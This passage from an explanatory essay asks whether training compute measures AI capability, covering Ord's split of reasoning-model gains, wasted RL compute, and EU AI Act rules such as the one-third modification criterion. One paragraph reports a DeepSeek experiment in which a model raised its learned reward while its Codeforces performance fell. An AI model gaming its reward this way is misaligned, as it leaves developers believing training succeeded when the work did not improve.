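The first bracket is the gain from training when output length is held equal, and the second is the gain from writing more. Ord estimated S_r(t₀) by fitting a trend to the reasoning model's scores at various output lengths and taking its value at the base model's length. He applied this to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that its base was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gains are in percentage points.

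| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

An earlier Epoch AI analysis divided the gain about equally. It compared the base model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched off, but the newer model's answers were still about twice as long.

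Ord's split has a weakness: it depends on the order of the two steps. He counts the gain from training first and the gain from longer answers second, but one could just as well lengthen the base model's answers first. Suppose that 30 times as many tokens would have gained the older Claude only 2 points on MATH. Training would then account for the other 32 of the 34 points instead of 6. Both splits add up to 34, so the sum gives no reason to prefer either one.

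Some evidence suggests that models without reasoning training make poor use of extra tokens. On problems from 2024 mathematics contests, DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens, and GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711. Taking the most common of 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens than R1 but hardly raised GPT-4o's score. On the 2024 AIME, a vote among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. GPT-4o isn't R1's base model, and voting among separate answers is a crude way to use tokens, so the comparison can't show how much of Claude's gain came from reasoning training and how much from extra tokens.

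Ord's figures come from three mathematics and science tests of one company's early reasoning model. Scores can't keep following a straight trend as they approach 100%, although he found that training's share was still the smaller one when he used a curved trend. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better base model than he assumed, RL's share would be smaller still. The method can't show how the shares would change with ten times more RL, because later models also differ in other ways.

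*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found that models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, while models trained with a tenth of that needed 1.6 million. The paper describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two figures differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders. The difference in inference compute is probably smaller still, because models trained with less compute tend to have fewer parameters and use fewer operations per token.

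His scores also levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. He concludes that longer answers make training compute a less reliable guide to capability, but not a useless one. The scores are averages over the best models in each group. Those models differ in recipe and release date, so some of the apparent benefit of training compute may come from better recipes.

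*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference compute in any measure of a model's performance. But a finished model has no fixed amount of inference compute, because the user or the company running it decides how long it can spend on a problem and can also give it tools. Scores at several stated inference budgets would therefore be more informative than a single total of training and inference compute.

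### Compute that taught little

A compute total can also be too high when a model trains repeatedly on the same data, because each pass adds as much to the total as the first. The European Commission (2025) bases its threshold of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models on eight examples, including a model with 2.6 billion parameters that was trained for 164 passes over 61 billion tokens. The Commission counts this as about 10 trillion tokens, or 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A single pass would have taken about 10²¹ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold.

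Repetition can be useful, since a model may need several passes over a text to learn what it contains. But repeating a small dataset eventually stops helping. When Ruoss and colleagues trained chess networks on only 10,000 games, those with 7 million or more parameters began to overfit, meaning that they got better on the training positions but worse on new ones. With 100,000 games, the problem disappeared. On the smaller dataset, the larger networks used more compute per position but gained less from it.

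In RL, the difficulty of the tasks determines how much compute goes to waste. With eight attempts and a success rate of p, the chance that all pass or all fail, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from, is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

The share of generated text that is discarded is 0.8% when the model passes half the time, 43% at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and 92% at 1% or 99%. A developer who trains on problems that the model almost always or almost never solves will therefore discard most of the text it generates.

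Avoiding this waste also takes compute. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) reports that one RL stage of Alibaba's Qwen 3 used fewer than 4,000 questions. Each had to be as hard as possible while still within the model's ability, and a model has to attempt questions repeatedly to find ones that qualify. The small number of questions makes the stage look as if it used less compute than it did.

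Some RL runs fail. DeepSeek first tried RL on a 7-billion-parameter model and on a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models tended to repeat themselves. DeepSeek's published total of 147,000 chip-hours doesn't include these attempts or its experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model. All of this work may well have helped the company make R1, but only through what its staff learned.

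Training can even make a model worse while adding to its compute total. In one DeepSeek experiment with a learned reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. The model had learned to increase its reward in ways that did not improve its programs.

### What European law counts

The EU's AI Act bases its presumption of systemic risk on cumulative training compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

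| Compute | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Updates to the model's parameters | Yes |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training the teacher in distillation | No |
| Training a reward model | No |
| Failed experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something | No |

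For the distilled Qwen model, the count under these rules is the 5 to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP in the second row of the earlier table, plus the compute used to train Qwen2.5-32B. If DeepSeek had published its 800,000 samples, the count would no longer include the compute used to create them, even though the student would be exactly the same model.

The Commission made the exception because a developer may be unable to tell public synthetic text from other public text. Excluding the teacher model's compute is also practical, because a company that trains on a competitor's outputs usually doesn't know how much compute the competitor used.

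For models without systemic risk, the guidelines use a narrower definition that counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". They don't specify whether this includes RL rollouts. If it doesn't, a language model's RL total would fall from 8N to 6N per token. For a system trained like AlphaGo Zero, which used almost all its compute for self-play, very little of the compute would count.

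### The one-third rule

The guidelines also use training compute to determine when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties. Their "indicative criterion" is that the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

The Commission gives three reasons for this. It expects a modification of this size to change the model significantly. Such a modification probably also uses a lot of data, which matters for the provider's duties on copyright and on summarising the training content. And if the original model has systemic risk, its provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change that risk.

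The threshold is a fraction because the same training data costs more compute on a larger model. With N parameters in both cases, N cancels:

(6 × N × D_new) / (6 × N × D_old) = D_new / D_old

For ordinary fine-tuning, the rule therefore compares the amount of fine-tuning text with the amount used in pretraining. The hypothetical model, pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, would need more than 3.3 trillion tokens of fine-tuning to exceed the threshold.

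If the company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own modification, unless the original model has systemic risk, in which case the company takes on the full duties for such models.

If Epoch is right that o1 took less than 10% extra compute, another company could have made it from GPT-4o without becoming a provider under the rule, even though o1 scored 29 points higher on GPQA. The rule wouldn't apply to OpenAI, because it made both models. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that further training by the original provider, whatever its size, remains part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model.

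The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training compute, and calls the rule forward-looking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of pretraining compute. But some modifications already exceed a third. Cursor's further training for Composer 2.5 used almost six times as much compute as its Kimi base model, which would put it at about 17 times the limit. The rule catches modifications by companies that can afford a great deal of RL, but misses those that use little compute to distil a strong teacher into an existing model.

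### Compute as a first filter

Legal compute thresholds can be justified even if compute doesn't measure what a model learned. Epoch AI argues that developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training begins, that others can audit the amount afterwards, and that it is comparable between companies. The most capable models will also probably continue to come from the companies that spend the most on compute. A threshold can therefore identify models that deserve closer examination without predicting how capable each one is.

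European law mostly uses the 10²⁵ threshold in this way. A provider should estimate its total before the main training run, to within 30%, and notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects to cross the threshold. It may then argue, for example with benchmark results, that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. Benchmarks can't replace compute at the first step because the model hasn't been trained yet.

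California's SB 53, a state law on the most advanced AI models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* cites Epoch estimates of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. By these estimates, both models exceed the European threshold but not the Californian one, although GPT-5 was among the best models in the world when OpenAI released it.

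The European figure has the opposite problem, because it catches more and more models as compute gets cheaper. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in MLex that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. The AI Act allows the Commission to adjust the number without new legislation, and experts and EU governments had called for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The Act changed on 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the amending regulation postponed duties for high-risk systems but rolled back nothing already in force. That would leave the 10²⁵ presumption in place. Under its own timetable, the Commission could start fining providers of general-purpose models a week after the change.

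Critics doubt that changing the threshold would be enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing threshold laws it examines imposes a duty on inference. It suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might need only 10²⁴ with enough sampling and reasoning at answer time, though these figures are illustrative rather than measured. The plateaus in Ruiloba Portilla's data suggest that on many tasks no amount of inference would make up for less training.

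Epoch accepts that regulators could correct for better pretraining recipes by updating the threshold from time to time. It thinks this won't work for distillation, reward models and reasoning training, because nobody knows how much each contributes per FLOP or how they interact. It recommends research on better measures, more testing of finished models, and rules aimed at particular applications or whole companies.

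Another option is to set a separate limit for each stage of training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. The lower limit reflects how much a small RL stage can add to a model's capability. That limit would still miss distillation, since the run that produced the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student used about 4% of the compute it allows.

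DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, but its training took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the amount that triggers the European presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. To do so for a model like R1, it would have to conclude from evidence other than the FLOP count that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.
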